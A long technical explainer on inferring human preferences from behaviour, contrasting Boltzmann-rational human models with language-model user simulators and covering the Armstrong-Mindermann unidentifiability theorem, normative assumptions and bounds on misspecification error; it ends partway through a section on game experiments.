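# Learning human values from a simulated human: what is lost when the human model is a learned simulator instead of a noisy optimizer

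## Two models of the human: the noisy optimizer and the learned simulator

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer people's preferences from their behavior. It exists because people are bad at writing their preferences down. Milli observed in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022) that it is hard to specify how a self-driving car should weigh distance from other cars against the speed limit and the time of arrival, yet a person who could never write that formula can still drive. People also reveal preferences without meaning to, such as when they switch a robot off in a panic or line up the shoes by the door.

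Value learning tries to recover a reward function, which scores states of the world or actions by how much the person wants them. An observer sees behaviour, which consists of samples from the person's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reward inference works back from behaviour to the reward function, and its best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning. By contrast, imitation learning uses the same recordings to copy the policy and, as Sun and van der Schaar explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), never builds a model of the reward. The difference matters once a machine has to help someone. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give the example of a person who goes for coffee every morning. A robot should learn from this that the person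 wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

Reward inference requires some link between what a person wants and what they do. The human model, which is whatever a learning system uses to predict a person's behaviour, provides that link.

### The noisy optimizer

The earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people act optimally. That assumption is brittle, because a single slip by the person rules out the reward function they really have. From about 2007 several groups settled on a softer version, in which better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones:

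$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))}$$

Here θ is the person's goal, and Q is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, meaning the total reward the person can expect from then on if they take it. This model is the noisy optimizer, which much of the literature calls Boltzmann-rational. The number β sets how good an optimizer the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity all the probability moves onto the best actions. A negative β describes someone who favours the worst actions.

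Milli justifies this shape with an entropy argument. If a person falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, many probability distributions over actions fit that shortfall. The exponential one has the highest entropy, so choosing it adds the fewest further assumptions about how the person goes wrong. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. Researchers have often simply left β at 1, a habit that Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues criticised in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023).

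Suppose a person picks tea over coffee. One hypothesis is that tea is worth 1 more to them than coffee, and the other is that coffee is worth 1 more than tea. With β = 1, the formula gives a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73, of picking tea under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. These two numbers are the likelihoods, the probabilities that the human model assigns to the observed behaviour if each hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the prior belief in its hypothesis and rescales the results to add up to 1. An observer who started at even odds therefore ends up 73% confident that the person prefers tea.

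A second cup of tea would raise the belief to 88%. Setting β = 3 would raise it to 95% after the first cup alone, so a good part of the conclusion comes from β, which nobody observed.

### The assistance game

An assistance game extends reward inference by having the assistant act in the same environment as the human instead of only observing. The two share one reward function, but only the human knows it at the start, so the assistant has to infer it from the human's actions while it is already helping.

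One of the idea's two origins is *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which describes an assistant that sees everything a person does but not their goal, such as cooking a particular dish or finding a folder on a computer. The person can follow any policy, which "need not be optimal in any sense". But for an assistant that has just met its user, the paper proposes starting with the belief that the user is close to rational and correcting that belief as evidence comes in.

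Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment. Two years later, in 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues arrived at a similar game in which the person is a player with a strategy, and so has a reason to teach the robot. For example, making a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to show a robot how to make coffee. It is better to explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human who acts optimally in isolation is, in general, not playing the game optimally.

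*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates why the choice of human model matters. A person and a robot are stacking blocks into one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, placing a block on the side is the only correct move for shape A and one of two equally good moves for shape B. A flawless builder of A makes that move with probability 1 and a flawless builder of B with probability ½, so seeing it can at most double the odds on A. If the robot started out more than two-thirds sure of B, it will finish B whatever the person does. Raising β does not help, because this calculation already takes β to be infinite. The problem arises because the robot's human model describes someone building alone. A robot that expects the person to choose moves partly for what they convey can avoid this problem.

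The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game allows human models other than the noisy optimizer. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to solve it without assuming that the human is rational.

### Why researchers turned to simulators

Noisy optimizers can be very bad at predicting people. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested one on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. The model was given the correct reward function, so it only had to predict the next move. In all three kitchen layouts, it did no better than random guessing. A neural network trained to imitate the players in other recordings did far better.

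Laidlaw and Dragan attribute this to the formula treating each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Suppose someone takes a longer route to work four days in a row. On the fifth day, a noisy optimizer given the person's destination still predicts the shorter route, as confidently as it did on the first. But people have habits, so their mistakes repeat. To account for this, Laidlaw and Dragan applied the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single courses of action, so that early moves could help predict later ones. The resulting model predicted nearly as well as imitation did.

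They also concluded that if a human model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour. This seems too strong, because a model that predicts behaviour poorly can still help recover roughly the right reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that a noisy optimizer with β fitted to data gave better reward inference than one with a default β, even for people with systematic biases.

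The formula is harder to apply to language because its denominator sums over everything the person could have done instead. Summing over every sentence a person might have said is infeasible, unlike summing over two drinks. Milli's version treats an instruction such as "avoid the rug" as a choice from a limited set of instructions, each matched to the robot movements that would satisfy it, and someone has to supply both the set and the matches.

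The goals are just as hard to list. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot that shops for cake ingredients. One user needs gluten-free flour, another wants strawberries, and no designer will think of every case. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), by largely the same group, adds that goals shift as people talk. For example, a user starts with cake ingredients in general, settles on a vanilla cake for 12, and then mentions that it must contain no dairy. A formulation in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change from round to round, but still draws each preference from a set of fixed size.

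Language models avoid these lists by generating text one fragment at a time. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next fragment, and the reward function is missing. In that sense, a language model is already a policy over sentences. If a developer prompts it to write as a user would, it becomes a simulator, a human model learned from data that produces human-like behaviour without maximizing an explicit reward.

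Laidlaw and Dragan note that imitation needs a lot of data from the specific setting and may fail outside it, while a noisy optimizer needs very little data and transfers more easily to new settings. The broad training of language models presumably makes this trade-off less severe, but general text is not the same as data on how a particular kind of user behaves in a particular kind of task.

### Kinds of simulator

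Simulated users existed before language models. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two kinds. Early ones followed an agenda built from a goal, which made them transparent but required a designer who knew the domain. Later ones used neural networks to learn from data and were harder to interpret.

Current simulators built on language models are of two main kinds. A role-playing simulator is a general language model prompted to act as a user, which is the most common approach according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on what real users wrote. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares several of each, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as role-playing simulators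 and UserLM-8B and SFTUser-14B as fine-tuned ones. The latter two were trained on WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

Reward inference depends more on whether the simulator takes a reward as input. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that any human model conditioned on a reward can be inverted to infer rewards. This inversion isn't possible for a simulator without that input.

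Suppose a simulator with no goal input has learned from many similar mornings to forecast, accurately, that the person in the earlier example will choose tea with 90% probability. It gives the same forecast whether the person is assumed to prefer tea or coffee, because it has no input for that preference. The two likelihoods therefore cancel in Bayes' rule, and after seeing the person choose tea, the belief that they prefer it stays at 50%, where it started. A forecast of 99.9% would also leave it at 50%. The noisy optimizer is equally uninformative when an action is equally likely under both goals, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remark; the first block in their stacking task is an example. There is also a theorem that even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not determine their reward function without further assumptions.

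A simulator that takes a goal in words does better. A developer can prompt it to play a person who wants tea, then a person who wants coffee, and compare how probable the real person's action is under each prompt. Suppose the host has already made a pot of tea. The simulator might give a probability of 0.95 that a guest who prefers tea will take it, and 0.80 that a guest who prefers coffee but does not want to be a nuisance will. The belief that the real guest prefers tea then rises only to 54%, which seems about right for a polite guest. A noisy optimizer could reach the same answer only if someone had included politeness in the reward function. But the simulator's construction does not guarantee that such coffee drinkers really take the tea 80% of the time.

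An imitation model can also be combined with a planner, which shifts its predictions of what people tend to do towards actions that serve a stated goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built simulated Minecraft players this way. The simplest version multiplies the imitation model's probability for each action by exp(β × value) and rescales. With the 90% forecast from before and β = 1, someone who prefers tea picks it with probability 0.96 and someone who prefers coffee picks tea with probability 0.77. Seeing a person choose tea therefore moves the belief that they prefer it to only 56%, compared with 73% under the noisy optimizer, because the imitation model already gives tea a high probability whatever the person prefers. This is an improvement if people in the data mostly drank tea out of habit, but if they drank it because they liked it, the combined model discounts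 good evidence about their preferences.

### Three jobs for a human model

One use of a human model is to supply likelihoods. Ma and colleagues (2024) use a role-playing simulator this way. They prompt a language model with each candidate goal, read off the probability it assigns to the user's actual sentence, and update the belief over goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) does the same for actions, querying the language model separately for each hypothesis about what the person prefers.

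A human model can also serve as the assistant's training partner. Training an assistant by reinforcement learning takes many conversations, and access to real users is limited, so the assistant practises on simulated ones. This use doesn't require computing a likelihood. The simulator receives a goal that the assistant does not, and the assistant learns by trial and error to respond to the simulator's hints. The learned behaviour suits real users only to the extent that they give similar hints.

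The simulator's remaining job is to rate the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) separates this from the partner's job by training a small assistant against several simulators and varying the source of the reward. In some runs the simulator assesses each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view, and in others an external judge does the scoring. With an unrealistic partner, the assistant practices with the wrong sort of person, but a sound judge can still assess whether it met the goal. An unreliable rater changes the goal itself, so more training only makes the assistant better at getting high ratings.

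## Why predicting behaviour perfectly does not reveal what a person wants

A simulator with no goal input can predict with 99.9% confidence that a person will choose tea without revealing whether the person likes tea. More data may not settle the question. In 2015 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem", in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must use the table to work out, even roughly, what the human wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open, and very hard even when the human makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

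An assistant with the lookup table, which simulates the human perfectly, could do anything the human can do, equally well. To do better, it would need to know which of the human's choices were mistakes, and the table does not contain that information. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". Standard machine learning does not supply such a model, because its measure of success is accuracy, and an accurate model of the human reproduces the mistakes too.

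Two years later, a theorem showed that the problem has no solution without further assumptions.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner is the process, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour, represented as a policy π, so p(R) = π.

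The observer knows the environment and the policy π exactly, so watching the person further would teach it nothing. Its task is to recover the planner p and the reward function R that produced π. Any pair of planner and reward function is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Knowing everything a person would do therefore does not rule out any reward function.

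A proof this short can look like a trick, but the same thing happens in the tea example from the previous section. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee and must pick one. Only four planners are possible:

| Planner | Choice if the person wants tea | Choice if the person wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what the person wants | tea | coffee |
| Picks what the person does not want | coffee | tea |
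| Always picks tea | tea | tea |
| Always picks coffee | coffee | coffee |

The person picks tea. Two planners explain this if they want tea, and two explain it if they want coffee. An observer who finds all four planners equally plausible gives tea a likelihood of ½ in both cases and learns nothing. An observer who puts 70% on the sensible planner and 10% on each of the others gets likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, and ends up 80% confident that the person wants tea. The difference between the two observers comes entirely from what they believed about planners beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann write the general case as

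$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and point out that the left side has no value until someone supplies P(p). They see this as an instance of David Hume's is–ought problem, the claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without an extra premise.

Reward inference also has a milder ambiguity, which exists even when the observer knows the planner. Doubling every reward changes nothing about what is best. Neither does "shaping", which replaces the reward r with

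$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

where *h* is any function of the situation, *s'* is the next situation and γ is the discount on future rewards. The *h* terms cancel from one step to the next, so a bonus for entering a situation is paid back on leaving it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that for a noisy optimizer, behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and no further. That is mostly harmless, because all these reward functions recommend the same actions in the environment where the observer learned them. When the planner is unknown, the candidates include a reward function and its exact opposite.

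### Three explanations that fit everything

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy whatsoever:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour anyway. An assistant that maximizes this reward has no reason to do one thing rather than another.
- **A greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.** The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account the person never makes a mistake, so an assistant has nothing to correct.
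- **An anti-greedy planner with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.** The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. On this account the person gets everything wrong, and an assistant would steer them towards anything they would not have done.

The greedy pair formalizes Christiano's point about mimicry. A developer arrives at the same pair by assuming that a person wants whatever the simulator predicts they will do.

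The anti-greedy pair comes from negating both a planner and its reward function, which also works on sensible explanations. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. If p and R explain someone's behaviour, then −p and −R explain it equally well, because the two minus signs cancel.

Opposite rewards can both be plausible explanations of the same behaviour. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. She loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and he has been betting as if he does. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win big, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but both lead her to call.

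Examining how Alice thinks could show which version of her is real, since one estimates probabilities from the cards and the other reads Bob. But this is little help to someone who has only a simulator of Alice. A model trained to reproduce her calls and folds need not reach them by the same steps, so inspecting it might reveal nothing about how she thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even an observer with access to the right algorithm would have to know what its internal variables stand for.

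### Why simplicity does not exclude them

In science, many theories can fit the same data, and researchers choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. This step takes very little code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code are also enough to build each of the three degenerate pairs from the policy. For example, the greedy pair's reward function can be written as "give 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0". All three are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. The constant depends on the programming language, and someone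 could design a language to make any chosen pair short, so the result assumes a language in which these basic operations take little code.

Simplicity also gives no principled reason to prefer a reward R to its opposite, −R, because a program that searches for the highest-scoring action is the same length as one that searches for the lowest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include exactly how biased a person is in every situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to include how much of each price was due to this bias, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, so choosing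 one explanation adds information that the policy lacks.

This is the weakest part of the argument. If brains compute actions from something like goals, a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to build them would be to construct the sensible pair first. In the reviews that NIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, published with the paper, one reviewer objected that an earlier draft had not justified its complexity assumption, but found the reply convincing. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would favour the sensible pair by only a few lines of code, and the opposite reward would remain about as simple as the true one.

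Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing slow programs seems at first to count against the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once per action to compare actions, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy and escapes the penalty. Penalizing only complicated reward functions favours the zero reward, and penalizing only complicated planners favours the greedy planner.

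### What the ambiguity could cost

A result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how well an assistant can do by cautiously choosing actions that are acceptable under every reward function the person could have. The result concerns a robot whose reward signal may be corrupted in any way, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an observer who sees behaviour that may be irrational in any way.

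The result is about regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects than it could have if it had known the true reward function. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose an assistant must choose between A and B ten times. Under one reward function A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and under the opposite one the values are reversed. An assistant that always chooses A has a regret of 0 if the first is true and 10, the maximum, if the second is. Choosing each option five times gives a regret of 5 in both cases. No strategy can get below 5 in both, because the two regrets always add up to 10. In general, the worst-case regret of any strategy is at least half of the maximum possible regret.

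This result gives full weight to reward functions that nobody has, so it does not predict how an assistant would do with real people. It does mean that caution cannot replace an assumption about the planner. The reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper include the fair remark that this part adds little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and that the main novelty is the failure of simplicity.

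### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Inferring what a person wants requires an assumption about which of their behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and behaviour alone cannot supply it. They note that people constantly judge one another's goals and errors, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

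Economists had reached a similar position a decade earlier. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine a person who always chooses cake over a painful death. Even if this person is perfectly rational, their choices are consistent with liking a painful death best of all when they have no say in it. No choice can test this, because offering a choice gives them a say. Köszegi and Rabin argue that every theory rests on something behaviour cannot show. They conclude that researchers should choose assumptions that are hard to dispute, not that preferences are unknowable.

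For example, suppose someone watches a fair coin land heads six times and then bets on tails, although betting on heads offers a better chance of a prize. If we assume that their liking for money does not depend on the coin, they must mistakenly believe that tails is due. If they now ask for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, they probably prefer blueberries, because they chose them for the outcome they think is more likely.

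#### People are close to optimal

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) considers two ways around the theorem, one of which is to assume that people are close to optimal. This assumption excludes opposite rewards, because a planner that minimizes reward is as far from optimal as possible. It does not exclude the greedy pair, under which everything the person does is optimal. To exclude that pair, an observer must also restrict the reward function or assume a more specific planner.

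The noisy optimizer is a more specific planner, and assuming that people plan this way narrows the possible rewards to the shaping family. One member of that family is the logarithm of each action's probability, up to a scaling factor, which is easy to compute from a perfect simulator. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an estimate of this sort differs from the true reward by a shaping term. If people were noisy optimizers, an assistant that maximized this estimate would do better than the person, because it would keep the person's preferred actions and drop the random slips. But random slips are the only errors this planner allows, so someone who takes the longer route to work every day out of habit would appear to prefer that route.

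Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. An assistant that attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Assuming less about a person's competence is safer, but it lets an observer infer less about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning and whose average shortfall from the best available reward shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can learn only which action this person prefers in each situation, not how much they prefer it or how they rank the other actions. An assistant needs that information when the preferred action is unavailable.

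#### Some goals are already known

The other way to get around the theorem is to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is known, then use it to infer goals in other tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player serving. Researchers can assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then infer from the player's choices how likely the player believes each serve is to succeed.

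Shah and colleagues also need to assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption achieves little on its own, because a person who consistently minimized −R would behave the same as one who consistently maximized R. Knowing a few of the person's goals rules out the minimizer, because the observer can then see that the planner moves towards the reward. Their experiments with this approach had mixed results.

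In practice, someone still has to decide that the server wants to win, so the approach relies on a normative assumption, though one that is easy to accept in this case.

The weak point is the assumption that biases learned from one task transfer to another. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and tasks with obvious goals, such as games, may be poor guides to those where an assistant most needs help.

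#### Experiments on the person

An observer who can intervene learns more than one who only watches, but still needs an assumption. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and may misperceive the results. Suppose the user mistakes 80% of successes for failures and 80% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 90% of the time then seems to succeed 26% of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time seems to succeed 74% of the time. With the same starting beliefs, a user who sees results correctly, in a world where the success rates are 26% and 74%, would behave in exactly the same way, so nobody can tell the two users apart from their choices.

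Confirmation bias is easier to detect. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user stops choosing it, while a user who was already confident in it explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test works because Biechy and colleagues compare only two types of user, both of whom want successes. Christiano's lookup table would already contain the person's reaction to a run of failures, and the theorem still applies to it.

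### Kasparov and the obvious answer

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. According to the theorem, his moves are compatible with him trying to lose and failing, but Russell objects that it would be ridiculous to believe this.

Armstrong, who reports the objection in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, agrees that it would be. But Armstrong has also played chess against a young daughter, tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failed to lose because she missed the trick available to her. A record of the moves might look much the same for Armstrong and Kasparov. People can tell the two cases apart because Kasparov was a world champion playing in public for $700,000, and they know what this usually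 means to someone.

Russell's objection shows that the necessary assumptions are often so weak that nobody would contest them, but it is less reassuring where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Köszegi and Rabin mention 18-year-olds who start on a lifelong addiction, who may be making a mistake or getting what they want. An assistant has no obvious answer to adopt in that case.

### Language models as a source of assumptions

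Armstrong proposes taking the assumptions from language models. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, and a model trained on it learns them. As a test, Armstrong told GPT-3, an early large language model, that Kasparov had made a slightly inferior queen move against Deep Blue, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The answer was that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov wanted to encourage, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

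These two examples are easy, and later models handle much harder ones, but they illustrate how a language model differs from a lookup table of behaviour. The model's training text contains statements about goals as well as descriptions of actions, so it has information that the theorem's observer lacks.

A language model's judgements depend partly on its developer. A reader who repeated Armstrong's prompts found that a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback gave the same sensible answers, while the original version gave a huge range of creative but unhelpful ones. The reader pointed out that the developer could have collected that feedback from different people and given them different instructions.

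Another commenter suggested using the model in the opposite direction, from goals to behaviour, as the role-playing simulators in the previous section do. The simulator then acts as the planner, and a description of the goal in words replaces the reward function.

Such a simulator can predict behaviour accurately and still attach its preference labels to the wrong people. In the earlier example of the polite guest, the simulator's probabilities of taking the tea were 0.95 for tea drinkers and 0.80 for coffee drinkers. If half of all guests prefer tea, it predicts that 87.5% will take it. Swapping the two numbers leaves that prediction unchanged. But after a guest takes the tea, the chance that they prefer it is 54% under the original simulator and 46% under the swapped one. No record of what guests drank can show which simulator is right. Adding records from other situations does not help,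 because the labels could be swapped there too.

Text in which someone states what a guest prefers breaks the tie, so the link between the words and what people value is only as good as those statements. A polite coffee drinker may tell the host that the tea is lovely and so be recorded as someone who likes tea. Narrators and bystanders make mistakes too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers discovered many cognitive biases only recently, so most writing about why people act as they do does not account for them.

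Asking the person avoids some of this. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used payments to encourage people to report which standard rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries. If a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. This gives an observer some evidence about which of their own choices people consider mistakes. But it still assumes that the endorsed rule should count for more than the original choice, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

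Armstrong adds that a model may use a phrase such as "human flourishing" fluently but not in the sense people do, and that nobody has a definition that covers every future situation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) similarly argues that a numerical reward, such as 7, gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents. A goal written in a prompt has the advantage that people can read it, but it too must refer to something in the person.

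There may be no single thing that a person wants. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes an agent made of three preference orderings that vote. Suppose they rank three outcomes as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By two votes to one, the agent chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The theorem guarantees that any reward function fits this agent when paired with a suitable planner, but none of these reward functions is what the agent really wants. For such cases, orthonormal suggests a more modest requirement that an assistant should not bring about one outcome when all three orderings prefer another that it could have brought about.

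## How errors in the human model become errors in the inferred reward

Even after a developer has settled which behaviour counts as a mistake and built a human model on that assumption, the model will be wrong in places, because nobody has a complete account of how people make decisions. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. If small mismatches caused only small errors in the inferred reward, developers could expect gradual improvements in the model to improve the reward too, but if small mismatches could cause large errors, a nearly correct model might be no safer than a poor one.

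### Overconfidence and omitted influences

Suppose a person choosing between A and B picks A six times and B four times. The observer starts at even odds and knows that one option is worth 1 more than the other, but not which. If the observer models the person as a noisy optimizer, each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β, and each choice of B divides them by the same amount. The four choices of B cancel four of the choices of A, so the final odds that A is better are e^(2β).

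With β = 0.5, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that A is better. With β = 3, the same ten choices give about 400 to 1. An observer who assumes β = 3 expects people to pick the better option 95% of the time, so six slips are far less likely than four. But even four slips in ten would have a probability of only about 0.08%. Bayes' rule compares the two hypotheses only with each other, so the odds do not reflect how badly both of them fit.

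If the person's real β is 0.5 and they prefer B, they will pick A in at least six of ten choices about 13% of the time. The observer who assumes β = 3 will then give odds of at least 400 to 1 that the person prefers A, and an assistant this confident has little reason to ask. Observing more choices would correct the mistake, since this person picks B more often in the long run.

More data does not help if the model omits something that influences the person. Suppose β really is 1 and A is worth 0.5 less than B, but A is the default option, and this pulls the person towards it as strongly as an extra reward of 1 would. They pick A with probability

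$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-0.5+1)}} \approx 0.62$$

An observer whose model leaves out the pull will conclude that A is worth 0.5 more than B, because that difference also predicts that A is chosen 62% of the time. After ten choices split 6 to 4, the odds favour +0.5 over the true value of −0.5 by 2.7 to 1, and after 100 choices split 62 to 38, by about 160,000 to 1. Checking the model's predictions will not expose the error, because the predicted choice rates are exactly right.

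A simulator can cause the opposite error if it has a pull that people lack, and language models have biases of their own. Suppose a simulator has a pull of +1 towards A, while the real person feels no pull and prefers A by 0.5. The person picks A 62% of the time, and the observer infers that the person prefers B.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether a limit on the error in the human model also limits the error in the inferred reward. The reward function has parameters θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded behaviour most likely under the human model. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model matches the person's policy exactly. It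 is the average amount by which the person's actions have a lower log-probability under the model than under that policy.

Their Theorem 2 shows that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recordings, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for this person is more than half of its largest possible value. The recordings need not be unusual, because every action in them is the one this person was most likely to take.

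The proof constructs an unusual person, who can be pictured choosing a setting on a slider from 0 to 1. This person prefers low settings but is strongly drawn to a tiny interval at the very top. The observer sees a single choice, which falls in that interval, and wrongly infers that the person prefers high settings. The interval is so narrow that the person's policy as a whole barely differs from a noisy optimizer's. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person would have to be strongly drawn to precisely the recorded actions while nearly identical actions remained improbable.

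Their Theorem 3 excludes people like this by adding a condition, and then gives a guarantee:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

Here θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred reward, π* is the person's policy, and π̃ is the human model. The average on the right is over the situations the person gets into. Halving the model's average divergence from the person halves the upper bound on the expected squared error.

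The condition is that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that, for any one action, the curve of its log-probability against the reward parameter must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The curve can therefore have only one peak. In Hong and colleagues' example, making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it to vanilla switch to vanilla.

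With unlimited data, the inferred reward fits the behaviour at least as well as the true reward does. The improvement in fit cannot exceed the divergence on the right-hand side of the bound, because no model predicts a person better than their own policy. If the true reward is a distance *d* from the inferred one, log-concavity means it fits worse by at least (c/2)d², so (c/2)d² is at most the divergence. This argument needs log-concavity only for the human model, which is the part a developer can examine.

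The default-option example satisfies the bound, even though the observer infers the opposite of the person's preference. If the difference in value lies between −1 and +1, c is about 0.2 for the noisy optimizer. The divergence is 0.12, so the squared error can be at most 1.25, and it is 1.

The divergence in the theorem compares the person's behavior with the model's predictions given the true reward. In the example, the model predicts that the person will pick A 38% of the time instead of 62%, even though its predictions are perfect given the inferred reward. The divergence therefore differs from ordinary prediction error, and nobody can measure it from recordings of people whose goals are unknown.

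#### Checks in games

Hong and colleagues tested whether errors in the inferred reward grow with errors in the human model in practice. In their first tests, on small grids, an agent could head past lava to a distant goal or take a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the observer had to infer the goal's reward. The simulated people either underestimated how often moves go astray or were short-sighted. In all three layouts, small divergences between the assumed human model and the simulated person came with small errors in the inferred reward.

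The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's position, and the simulated players either misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

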